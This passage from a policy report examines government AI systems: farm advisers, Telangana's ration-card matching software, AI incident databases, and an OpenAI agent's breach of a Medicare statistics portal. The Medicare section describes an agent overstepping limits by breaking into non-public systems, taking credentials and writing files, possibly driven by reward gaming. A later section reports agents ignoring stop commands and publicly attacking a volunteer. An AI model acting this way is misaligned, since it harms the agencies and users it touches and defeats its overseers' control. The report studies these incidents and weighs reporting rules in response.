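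Field tests of conversational AI advisers have mostly examined the conversation itself. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (2026), published by the food-policy research institute IFPRI, describes a voice adviser that handled more than 5,000 minutes of live calls in Telugu and Tamil. The developers used the calls to check accuracy, usability and the quality of responses. Farmers had complained that even correct answers sounded like a textbook, so the developers retrained the system on recorded conversations between scientists and farmers. A more natural voice could also make wrong advice more persuasive. If each call lasts five minutes, the test covered about 1,000 calls, enough for agronomists to find common mistakes. But they cannot tell from the calls what happened to the harvest.

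### How a phased release could measure the effect

Governments often introduce a service in stages anyway, and if they choose the order by lot, each stage becomes an experiment. In November 2026 the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy reported that Telangana was moving to offer Bharat-VISTAAR's services in Telugu. The state could give the Telugu version to half of its villages in the first season and to the rest a year later. Let $\bar Y_0$ and $\bar Y_1$ be average farm income before and after the first season. The estimated effect is

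$$(\bar Y_1^{\text{early}}-\bar Y_0^{\text{early}})-(\bar Y_1^{\text{late}}-\bar Y_0^{\text{late}}).$$

Suppose average income in both groups starts at 50,000 rupees. After a good monsoon, it rises to 53,000 in the villages with the service and 54,000 in those still waiting for it. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the service raised average income by 3,000 rupees, although the service had lowered it by 1,000.

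The lottery should choose whole villages, because most farmers in the Telangana trial got their weather information from other farmers. If only half the farmers in a village had the service, they would pass its advice to the other half, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

The number of villages matters too. If $n$ households in each group come from villages with $m$ surveyed households apiece, the margin of error for the difference in a single season's results is about

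$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of yields between households and $\rho$ is the correlation between households in the same village. Suppose $\sigma$ is 40% of the average yield, $\rho$ is 0.1 and surveyors visit five households per village. With 100 villages in each group, as in the forecast trial, the margin is about six percentage points, so a 5% loss could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 villages in each group it is about two points. Few researchers could pay for a trial that large, but a ministry that texts 38 million farmers could run one at little extra cost.

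PxD ran a randomized comparison alongside the 2025 forecasts. In Odisha, farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks (local administrative areas) received a recorded phone call as well as the text message, while those in 61 other blocks received only the text. Surveyors interviewed 2,058 farmers across the two groups about their planting and harvests. Because both groups got the text, the study can measure the effect of adding the call but not the effect of the forecast itself. PxD lists the study as completed, with no results.

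### How a false match removes a household

Telangana's ration cards, officially called food security cards, let poor families buy rice for one rupee a kilogram when the market price is about 40. To qualify, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It also cannot own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or have a member with a regular job.

In 2016 the state began checking these conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system built by Posidex that combines information from as many as 30 government databases. The databases share no common identifier and record names in different ways, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. According to Amnesty International (2024), this kind of software, known as entity resolution, usually discards pairs of records that clearly do not match, then scores the remaining pairs on how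 similar their names, addresses and other details are. If a pair scores above a set threshold, the software treats both records as belonging to one person.

*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes how the software tagged Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, as the owner of a car that belonged to Syed Hyder Ali. The state had cancelled the family's ration card in 2016, and in 2021 it cited the car when it refused them a new card. Syed Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, found the car's real owner with help from a local nonprofit. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then refused her because of her family's income, even though it was below the limit. When the investigation was published, she had gone without subsidized food for more than seven years.

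One false match is enough to disqualify a family, so errors accumulate as the state adds checks. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports that the state considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card. If each of 17 checks wrongly flagged 1% of eligible families, independently of the others, the share flagged at least once would be

$$1-0.99^{17}\approx 16\%.$$

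The threshold matters even more. Amnesty International notes that engineers often set one by giving each kind of error a cost and minimizing the total. Let $W$ be the cost of wrongly removing an eligible family and $M$ the cost of letting an ineligible one keep its card. Removing a family is then worthwhile only if the probability that the match is correct exceeds

$$t=\frac{W}{W+M}.$$

If the state considers a wrongful removal ten times as bad as a missed removal, it should require 91% certainty before removing a family. If it considers only its own budget, $W$ is zero, because a wrongly removed family costs it nothing, and any match would justify removal. Outsiders don't know what threshold Telangana chose. Posidex advertises that the system can save a state "a few hundred crores every year" (a crore is ten million rupees), and the state's presentation to the World Bank mentioned savings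 first and false accusations much later.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of the state's IT department, defends the system by saying that local officials used to decide eligibility at their own discretion, which led to corruption. India's welfare schemes have indeed long lost money to corruption. Ranjan also told South First, in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, that the algorithm had become up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications, compared with 84% before.

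If that means the system catches 95% of ineligible families, the figure doesn't measure how many eligible families it removes. Suppose 5% of a million families are ineligible. A system that catches 95% of them removes 47,500. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the eligible families, it removes another 47,500, so half of the families that lose their cards should have kept them.

Officials, much like Poland's job counsellors, could overrule the software but had to supply reasons and evidence. Al Jazeera found that they often accepted the algorithm's result even after families had proved it wrong. This was overreliance, and a visit to Bee's home could have corrected the error in her case.

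### What the court-ordered checks found

From 2014 to 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The software cannot have caused all of these, because the state did not use it for food cards until 2016. An activist, S. Q. Masood, brought a case on behalf of the excluded families in 2020, and the state's High Court dismissed it the next year. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India called that dismissal "cryptic" and ordered the state to carry out field checks on every card it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive.

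By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. Al Jazeera concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. The figures do not establish that minimum, because they cover only people who applied. Applicants may have been unusually sure that they were eligible, which would make the rate too high for cancelled cards in general. The rate could also be too low, because the poorest families may never have heard about the checks and officials may have relied on the same faulty matches in rejecting applicants.

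The plausible range is therefore wide. The 15,471 approvals are 0.8% of the 1.9 million cancelled cards. If the approval rate held for all the applications, about 37,000 families would get their cards back, and if it held for every cancelled card, about 143,000 would. These figures would not show how many exclusions the software caused, since some families may have lost their cards for other reasons or become eligible later. Field visits to a random sample of 1,000 families with cancelled cards would have given an estimate of the share who were eligible, accurate to within about two percentage points.

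### Why excluded households are missing from the data

Samagra Vedika's own records could not reveal these errors, because a family that wrongly lost its food rations looks the same in the database as one that was correctly removed. The state at first described everyone it had removed as a fraudulent claimant and counted the money it had saved. A later check can find an ineligible family that keeps its card, because the family is still on the list, but the state learns that it has removed an eligible family only if the family complains. Agencies that used fraud-risk models in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom lacked information about the claims they did not investigate, whereas Telangana lacked information about the families whose cards it had cancelled.

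Outsiders could not examine the software either, because the state refused to release the source code or data formats on the grounds that Posidex had "rights over" them. India's freedom-of-information law allows such secrecy only if the public interest does not outweigh it, and Amnesty International says the state never weighed the two. Amnesty therefore tried in 2023 to buy EntityMatch, the general Posidex product underlying Samagra Vedika, and test it with made-up records. It gave up after a year's work because the software cost too much.

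Bee's exclusion was a harmful failure, and officials made it worse by deferring to the software. Samagra Vedika may also be a "broad only" case of misalignment if the state tuned it to save money at the expense of eligible families. Proving that would require knowing the system's threshold and the weight assigned to each kind of error, and randomly auditing cancelled cards.

In January 2024 South First reported that Telangana was using the same software to vet applications for new ration cards. The state has since begun issuing them, after what Deccan Chronicle's *New ration cards being issued after 10 years in TG* calls a decade-long wait. Amnesty International lists similar systems in Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir.

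### India's proposed AI incident database

The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 proposed a national database of AI incidents. The database did not yet exist in February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed preparing the groundwork as a short-term task and launching the database as a medium-term one. The same document praises India's "deployment-first philosophy" and says that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before "cautionary restraint". By February 2026, Kisan e-Mitra had answered millions of queries and Telangana had been using Samagra Vedika for about a decade.

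The plan calls for a "federated" system with local reporting and feedback, which would presumably let different agencies collect and share reports. It would track harms caused by AI so that regulators can learn from them and base risk assessments on Indian evidence. That would be valuable because international databases rely heavily on press coverage and can easily miss cases like a family in Hyderabad losing its rice ration. The published summary does not specify what a report would contain or who would have to file one.

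Those details will determine whether the database can record cases like Bee's. Families cannot report an AI error if they don't know that software flagged them, so agencies would have to tell them whenever software played a part in a refusal. The database would also need to accept reports from groups such as the nonprofit that traced the car's owner, since many affected people will not file their own. For farm advice, even an ideal reporting form would miss most of the harm, because a farmer with a poor harvest rarely knows whether the advice was to blame. The ministry would have to look for that harm by comparing villages that have a service with villages still waiting for it.

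## An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was doing web research as part of OpenAI's internal training and testing, and the Australian government had not deployed it.

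The breach comes closer than any of the government deployments to misalignment on the narrow view, in which the model itself pursues something its developer did not intend. Its records are also unusually public. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

### The task and the break-in

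OpenAI gives its models research questions that users might ask. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's explanation that the model had difficulty finding the information and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

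The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the spending figure when it read the service's source code.

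OpenAI's statement covers four government bodies, and what its models did ranged from near-ordinary use to a break-in.

| Body | What OpenAI says its models did |
|---|---|
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Queried a public mapping tool, which also returned configuration details and logs |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results |
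| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public statistics, and tried but failed to get past access controls |
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files |

### How OpenAI found the breach

In July another OpenAI agent hacked a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other victims, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. By October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the company was using AI models and some 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

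The search was possible because OpenAI had recorded what its agents did before anyone knew what to look for. The US Department of Veterans Affairs could not have run a similar search because its notes were untagged. Monitoring online reports of AI scheming would not have exposed the breach, since no outside user saw the Medicare run.

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If it searched two billion runs, and 100 of them affected one organisation each, the rate would be one run in 20 million. That rate would understate the risk, because many runs may have had no internet access or involved only easy questions. It would be more useful to divide by the number of runs in which an agent was online and could not find what it needed by permitted means.

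It is also unclear how many incidents the search missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs would help little, because at rates this low even 10,000 runs would almost certainly include no break-ins. OpenAI could instead plant records of staged break-ins among the real run records and count how many the search finds.

Services Australia has a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, but the agency learned of the breach from an OpenAI email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. The portal's design may have made the intrusion harder to spot. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal answers anonymous queries, so there was no stolen account or failed login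 to raise an alarm.

### How the warning travelled

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. The table shows where the time went, using Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
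| First reading to the Prime Minister's office | 11 to 19 September | 8 |
| Prime Minister's office to public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August at the latest, so it may have known for more than 29 days before it wrote. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it is better to give notice "even with partial information".

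OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found it the next afternoon, a Friday, during a daily inbox check. Staff began checking whether the flaw was real on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, adds that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, the same day. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

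The wording of the email may have contributed to the slow response. It described a "security vulnerability", and staff treated it as one. They tested whether the vulnerability existed, and their security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". But the email also disclosed that an AI model had already used the vulnerability, which made it a report of an intrusion. It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to recognise that this was an intrusion.

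OpenAI had other opportunities to raise the matter. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and said Altman had not mentioned it. A week after the email, OpenAI disclosed six new incidents of concerning model behaviour and updated its framework for reporting misalignment (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*).

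### How much harm the agent did

OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agrees, and called the breach "minor" in terms of privacy. This was therefore a near miss for Medicare patients, although Services Australia still had to investigate and repair its system.

OpenAI's account of what the agent took has changed, however. In its email of 10 September, the company said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company's first public account was also narrower than its private one. Novaknown reports that on 24 September OpenAI acknowledged access to aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese alleged that the agent had also written files to a server. OpenAI had already admitted in the 10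 September email that the agent had written a small test file. These differences may simply mean that OpenAI was still investigating, but they are a reason to treat "no evidence" as provisional until someone outside the company has checked.

Most of the government's criticism was about how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint about the delay, and a later ministerial release called the disclosure "inadequate". But after OpenAI apologized, Albanese described the company as constructive and open in its dealings with the government, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

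### Gaming, over-persistence or weak security?

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called the breach "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task" in the *Terms of Reference* it issued on 24 September for a review. Officials wrote that description before the review had started and based it on what OpenAI had told them, so it is not an independent finding.

Weak security explains how the agent got in, but not why it tried. The portal had a flaw that took little skill to exploit, and within days the government had ordered departments to urgently review their outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI was also at fault for letting a model without the full safeguards of its public products use the live internet. But the agent had already tried and failed to get past the controls at the Institute of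 Health and Welfare. If the Medicare portal had been equally secure, the agent might have behaved the same way without anyone in Australia hearing about it.

Specification gaming would explain the attempt if OpenAI's scoring rewarded it. If the scoring only compared the model's figure with the correct one, a figure from a hacked server would score as high as one from a published table, even though the exercise was meant to make the model better at using public information. In a training run, a high score would also have made the model more likely to break in again. OpenAI's statement refers to "training and evaluation" together, so it is unclear whether this run could have changed the model.

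Over-persistence means the agent kept working on its question after it had run out of permitted ways to answer it. This explanation best fits OpenAI's account, in which the agent was looking for the original figure throughout. The two explanations can both be true, because a model that gets credit for answers but none for admitting that a figure is unavailable will learn not to give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, and "difficult tasks without a safe exit", but in connection with the July incident.

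On either explanation, the agent was pursuing the goal that OpenAI had given it, which is the best argument against calling it misaligned. But as a step towards that goal, it also sought access to a closed system, which OpenAI had not authorised. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment also requires the system to act knowingly. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. If so, it had enough information to recognise that access was restricted. It also wrote files to the server, which is hard to explain if it had mistaken everything it reached through a public website for public material.

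"Narrow" is therefore the best label, though this is a mild example under a definition that refers to causing harm, because the harm was small. The label is also provisional, because the public evidence about the agent's behaviour comes mostly from OpenAI's summaries. The tabled documents show what people wrote to each other about the breach, but an investigator would need records of the run itself to choose between the explanations.

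| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The agent's full instructions | Whether OpenAI had told it to use only public sources |
| The transcript, including any written reasoning | Whether it recognised the blocks as prohibitions and considered stopping |
| The scoring rule and the score for this run | Whether breaking in paid off, as specification gaming requires |
| Other runs of the same question | How often the agent gave up, guessed or tried to break in |
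| Services Australia's server logs | Whether OpenAI's account of what the agent took is complete |

OpenAI would have all of these except the server logs. It could also rerun the question on a sealed copy of the relevant websites, with and without telling the model that "not publicly available" is an acceptable answer. If telling the model this cut break-in attempts from, say, 50 in 1,000 runs to almost none, the likely cause of the attempts would be the lack of an acceptable way to stop. A low rate in both versions would be weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the copy as a test might behave better than on the real internet.

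OpenAI has since tightened network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. Restrictions can prevent another breach without changing what the model is inclined to do, so the company would learn more by counting blocked attempts than successful ones.

### The review and the planned law

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from the department's review. It did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they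 would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic added that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

A deadline for developers to report a breach after discovering it could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, when the evidence was unread in OpenAI's records, or the nine days the warning spent inside the government.

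Two of the other recommendations may work against each other. One asks the government to explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The other asks it to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, favours criminal liability for the people in charge because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. But Services Australia learned of this breach only because OpenAI reported it, and a company that fears prosecution may search its records less thoroughly. The government could reduce that risk by counting a prompt search and report as reasonable steps, and by treating concealment as the more serious offence.

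Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The government is considering rules that would require AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to maintain security controls at every stage of development, which would cover unreleased models like this one. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. When reporters asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

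## What the public AI incident databases record about governments

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email sent by the company responsible. Journalists, lawyers and auditors expose most other government failures, and three public databases collect what they publish: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository.

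### How each database finds and admits incidents

The AIID depends on volunteers. By about May 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors send in an article they happened to read, though some use keyword alerts. Human editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident, which the AIID defines as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AIID uses "variant" for an event with similar causes and harms to an earlier incident, and "issue" for a harm that has not yet happened.

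The OECD's automated monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news-tracking platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so coverage of the same story weeks later can create a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

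People curate the incidents in both the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that both databases rely on voluntary reports but use different definitions and reporting mechanisms.

| Database | Where reports come from | Who admits them | Size, about May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers, who mostly send news articles | Human editors | 1,460 incidents |
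| OECD's AIM | Automated news feed | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC | Voluntary reports | Human curators | Probably over 1,000 incidents that the AIID lacks |

The last figure is an estimate from the most recent joint count. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases in September 2026 and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, and the monitor supplied the other 6,129. The monitor's count is a third lower than its own total in May because the researchers removed reports that involved no actual harm, merged repeated entries and credited any overlap to the other two databases.

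### How many entries concern governments

The number of recorded incidents on any subject depends heavily on the database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The paper excluded duplicates, so some cases may have appeared in more than one database, but someone who consulted only the AIID would still get a very different idea of the scale of the problem from someone who used the monitor.

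The available figures for governments are even rougher. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists public administration, along with health and social work, among the most affected domains in a version of the AIID annotated by the research centre CSET. The monitor tags entries by industry, but it puts governments under "Government, security, and defence", so a simple count would combine civilian agencies, such as benefits offices, with armed forces.

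Searching by agency has other problems. The AI Incident Database's page *Department for Work and Pensions* lists three incidents for the British department. One combines complaints about suspended benefit payments with a separate Home Office system that checked marriages. Another concerns how Universal Credit calculates single mothers' earnings, and only the third is about the housing-benefit model. A similar page covers only incidents that harmed the Australian government, and it lists three: the Deloitte report described below, a phishing campaign that impersonated welfare agencies, and grant reviewers who pasted applications into ChatGPT. Robodebt has its own entry in the database but is missing from that page because the government was not the victim.

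### The Deloitte report for Australia

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system behind its automated welfare penalties was working as intended. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cost about A$440,000. Paoli (2025) reported that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. Its summary of *Amato*, a court challenge to a debt raised under Robodebt, also contained errors.

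A welfare academic noticed the false references, and a journalist raised them with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Emails released by the department show that it demanded an explanation from Deloitte on 22 August, 49 days after the date on the report. The false references included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

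On 2 September Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department replied that it had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code, and that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. The department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte issued a corrected report on 26 September and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

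Deloitte's staff overrelied on the AI tool when they could have looked up the references. The failure was also harmful, because the government paid for defective work. The tool may have gamed its instructions by inventing sources so that every citation looked complete, but confirming this would require the prompts and outputs.

### Three entries compared

| | MiDAS | UK housing-benefit model | Deloitte report |
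|---|---|---|---|
| Date of incident in the AIID | 1 October 2013 | 23 June 2024 | 22 August 2025 |
| What that date marks | The system's launch | The first press reports | The journalist's query to the department |
| News reports and other documents linked | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk category assigned by software | Lack of capability or robustness | Unequal performance across groups | False or misleading information |
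| Figures for harm | Over 34,000 people falsely accused | Over 200,000 claims wrongly flagged | None |
| Figures for exposure | None | None | None |

The dates follow no common rule. The entries show when an incident happened, not when the editors added it, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) did not yet exist when MiDAS was making its accusations. The earliest article linked to the MiDAS entry (*インシデント 373* on the Japanese page) dates from 2016, after the agency had switched off automatic fraud decisions. If the AIID numbers its entries in order, it added the housing-benefit model, number 738, within weeks of the first press reports, because number 740 is dated 10 July 2024. But the department had already been using the model for three years.

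Databases can also date the same event differently. Another Deloitte report with false citations covered the health workforce in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The AIID dates that incident to May 2025, while OECD's *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny* (2025) is dated 26 November. Researchers comparing the two halves of 2025 would put the event in a different half depending on which database they used.

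The categories are a poor guide to causes. MiDAS is labelled "lack of capability", but it did what its managers had asked, and the main fault was in the rules. The entry's description is more useful because it says the agency designed the system to cut costs and let it decide cases without human oversight. For the housing-benefit model, the software assigned a category for differences between groups, but the AI Incident Database describes no such difference. The description attributes the problem to overreliance on automation, but the published figures show only that too many flags were wrong.

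*Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors*, the OECD monitor's entry on the Australian report, attributes the errors to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The released letters name no model, and they distinguish the tool the department had approved for analysing code from the AI that Deloitte staff used on the citations. The monitor's software may have confused the two tools. The OECD marks the entry's text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

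People also find it hard to classify causes from news reports. Jiao and colleagues had two team members independently code 150 incidents. Their agreement on how the system had failed was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is usually required for firm conclusions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers and deployers can collect the details needed to explain a failure.

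None of the three entries gives a figure for exposure. The AIID quotes an 85% error rate for MiDAS, but that rate covers only findings that the computer made alone and the agency later reviewed. To measure exposure, a reader would need the number of claims the housing-benefit model scored and, for the Deloitte entry, the number of AI-assisted reports consultants have written for governments.

The number of articles linked to an incident doesn't measure its severity, since it mainly reflects press interest. A problem with a consultancy's footnotes and a set of 200,000 needless investigations would look equally serious by this count if each had five linked reports.

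### The stages between a harm and a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a database:

1. **Detection:** someone can notice the harm.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognizes that AI was involved.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and it survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
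6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If $H$ is the number of harms and $p_1$ to $p_6$ are the shares that pass each stage, the expected number of listed harms is

$$N=H\,p_1p_2p_3p_4p_5p_6.$$

Suppose government systems cause 10,000 harms in a year. The pass rates in this example are invented.

| Stage | Share that pass | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20% | 2,000 |
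| Attribution | 10% | 200 |
| Recording | 50% | 100 |
| Disclosure | 20% | 20 |

Only 20 reports reach the public, and the database may miss or exclude some of those. The same 20 reports could also result from 100,000 harms if people recognized AI's role only 1% of the time. Nobody can work out the number of harms from the database without knowing how often people recognize AI's role, how often those cases become public, and how often the database includes them.

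The Deloitte errors passed all six stages partly because of luck. A reader who knew the field recognized that the books did not exist, and the department kept its letters and had to release them. When a benefits model wrongly flags people, most of them have no equivalent clue. Many cases at the US Department of Veterans Affairs would have failed at the attribution stage, because its safety-reporting form had no category for AI.

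The organizations involved in AI incidents rarely disclose them. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies that supplied or used the AI, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Government agencies do not file such documents.

How likely an incident is to be recorded also depends on the kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic events with vocal, English-speaking victims, and to miss slow, diffuse harm to marginalized people.

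### Searching public posts for scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to avoid relying on news by looking for evidence that users had posted themselves. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat, and found 3,391,950. They used a cheap language model to discard posts clearly unrelated to scheming, which left 183,420. They then used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to score each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing experiments and duplicates left the 698 incidents from which they calculated the monthly rise.

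In the highest-scoring case, with 8 points, a coding agent published a blog post accusing a volunteer of prejudice after he rejected its proposed change to a popular software library. Another agent archived or deleted hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop, which could easily happen in a government office.

Most of the evidence is weaker. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would have left only 182. Many of the 895 could also be false positives. If the scoring model wrongly passed just 0.25% of the 183,420 posts, that would account for about 460 of them. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But they had selected those posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test does not show how many false positives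 there were among ordinary posts.

The project shows that the usual databases miss many incidents, since the AIID had captured only a small fraction of those the researchers found. However, people who post about AI on X tend to work in technology, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that the sample probably under-represents use in government and health care. A caseworker who sees a chatbot invent a claimant's income is also unlikely to post a screenshot, because the file is confidential.

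Several popular AI agents came out during the study, so the monthly rise may simply reflect more people using them.

### Separating harm from exposure

The method that Mengesha and colleagues propose is meant to distinguish a system that is becoming more harmful from one that is merely reaching more people. The analyst starts with a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates total harm, $H$, and exposure, $E$, in two periods and calculates the trend in harm per exposure:

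$$\Delta=\ln\frac{H_2/H_1}{E_2/E_1}.$$

A negative value means that each use has become less harmful, even if total harm has risen.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Analysts use direct measurements if they exist, and otherwise combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analysts abstain and label the question "unclassifiable". They also abstain if they cannot reliably tell the trends apart. Abstaining keeps them from treating missing data as an absence of harm.

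The method works best for self-driving cars, because American regulators require crash reports and the industry publishes mileage. Recorded crashes in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage grew faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the researchers put the chance that the trend was "mitigating" at 91%.

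In their main example, on chatbots and self-harm, conversations with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. This also suggests "mitigating", but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's own figures for undesired responses. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes from the improvement OpenAI reported, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots.

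In the example closest to government decisions, the researchers declined to estimate how many people American police wrongly arrest because of facial recognition errors. Campaigners had documented two cases a year, while federal agencies alone had made about 60,000 searches in total. State and local police make most of the searches but keep no systematic count of them. The number of cities using the technology was also uncertain because the last survey dated from 2020.

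### Applying the template to the housing-benefit model

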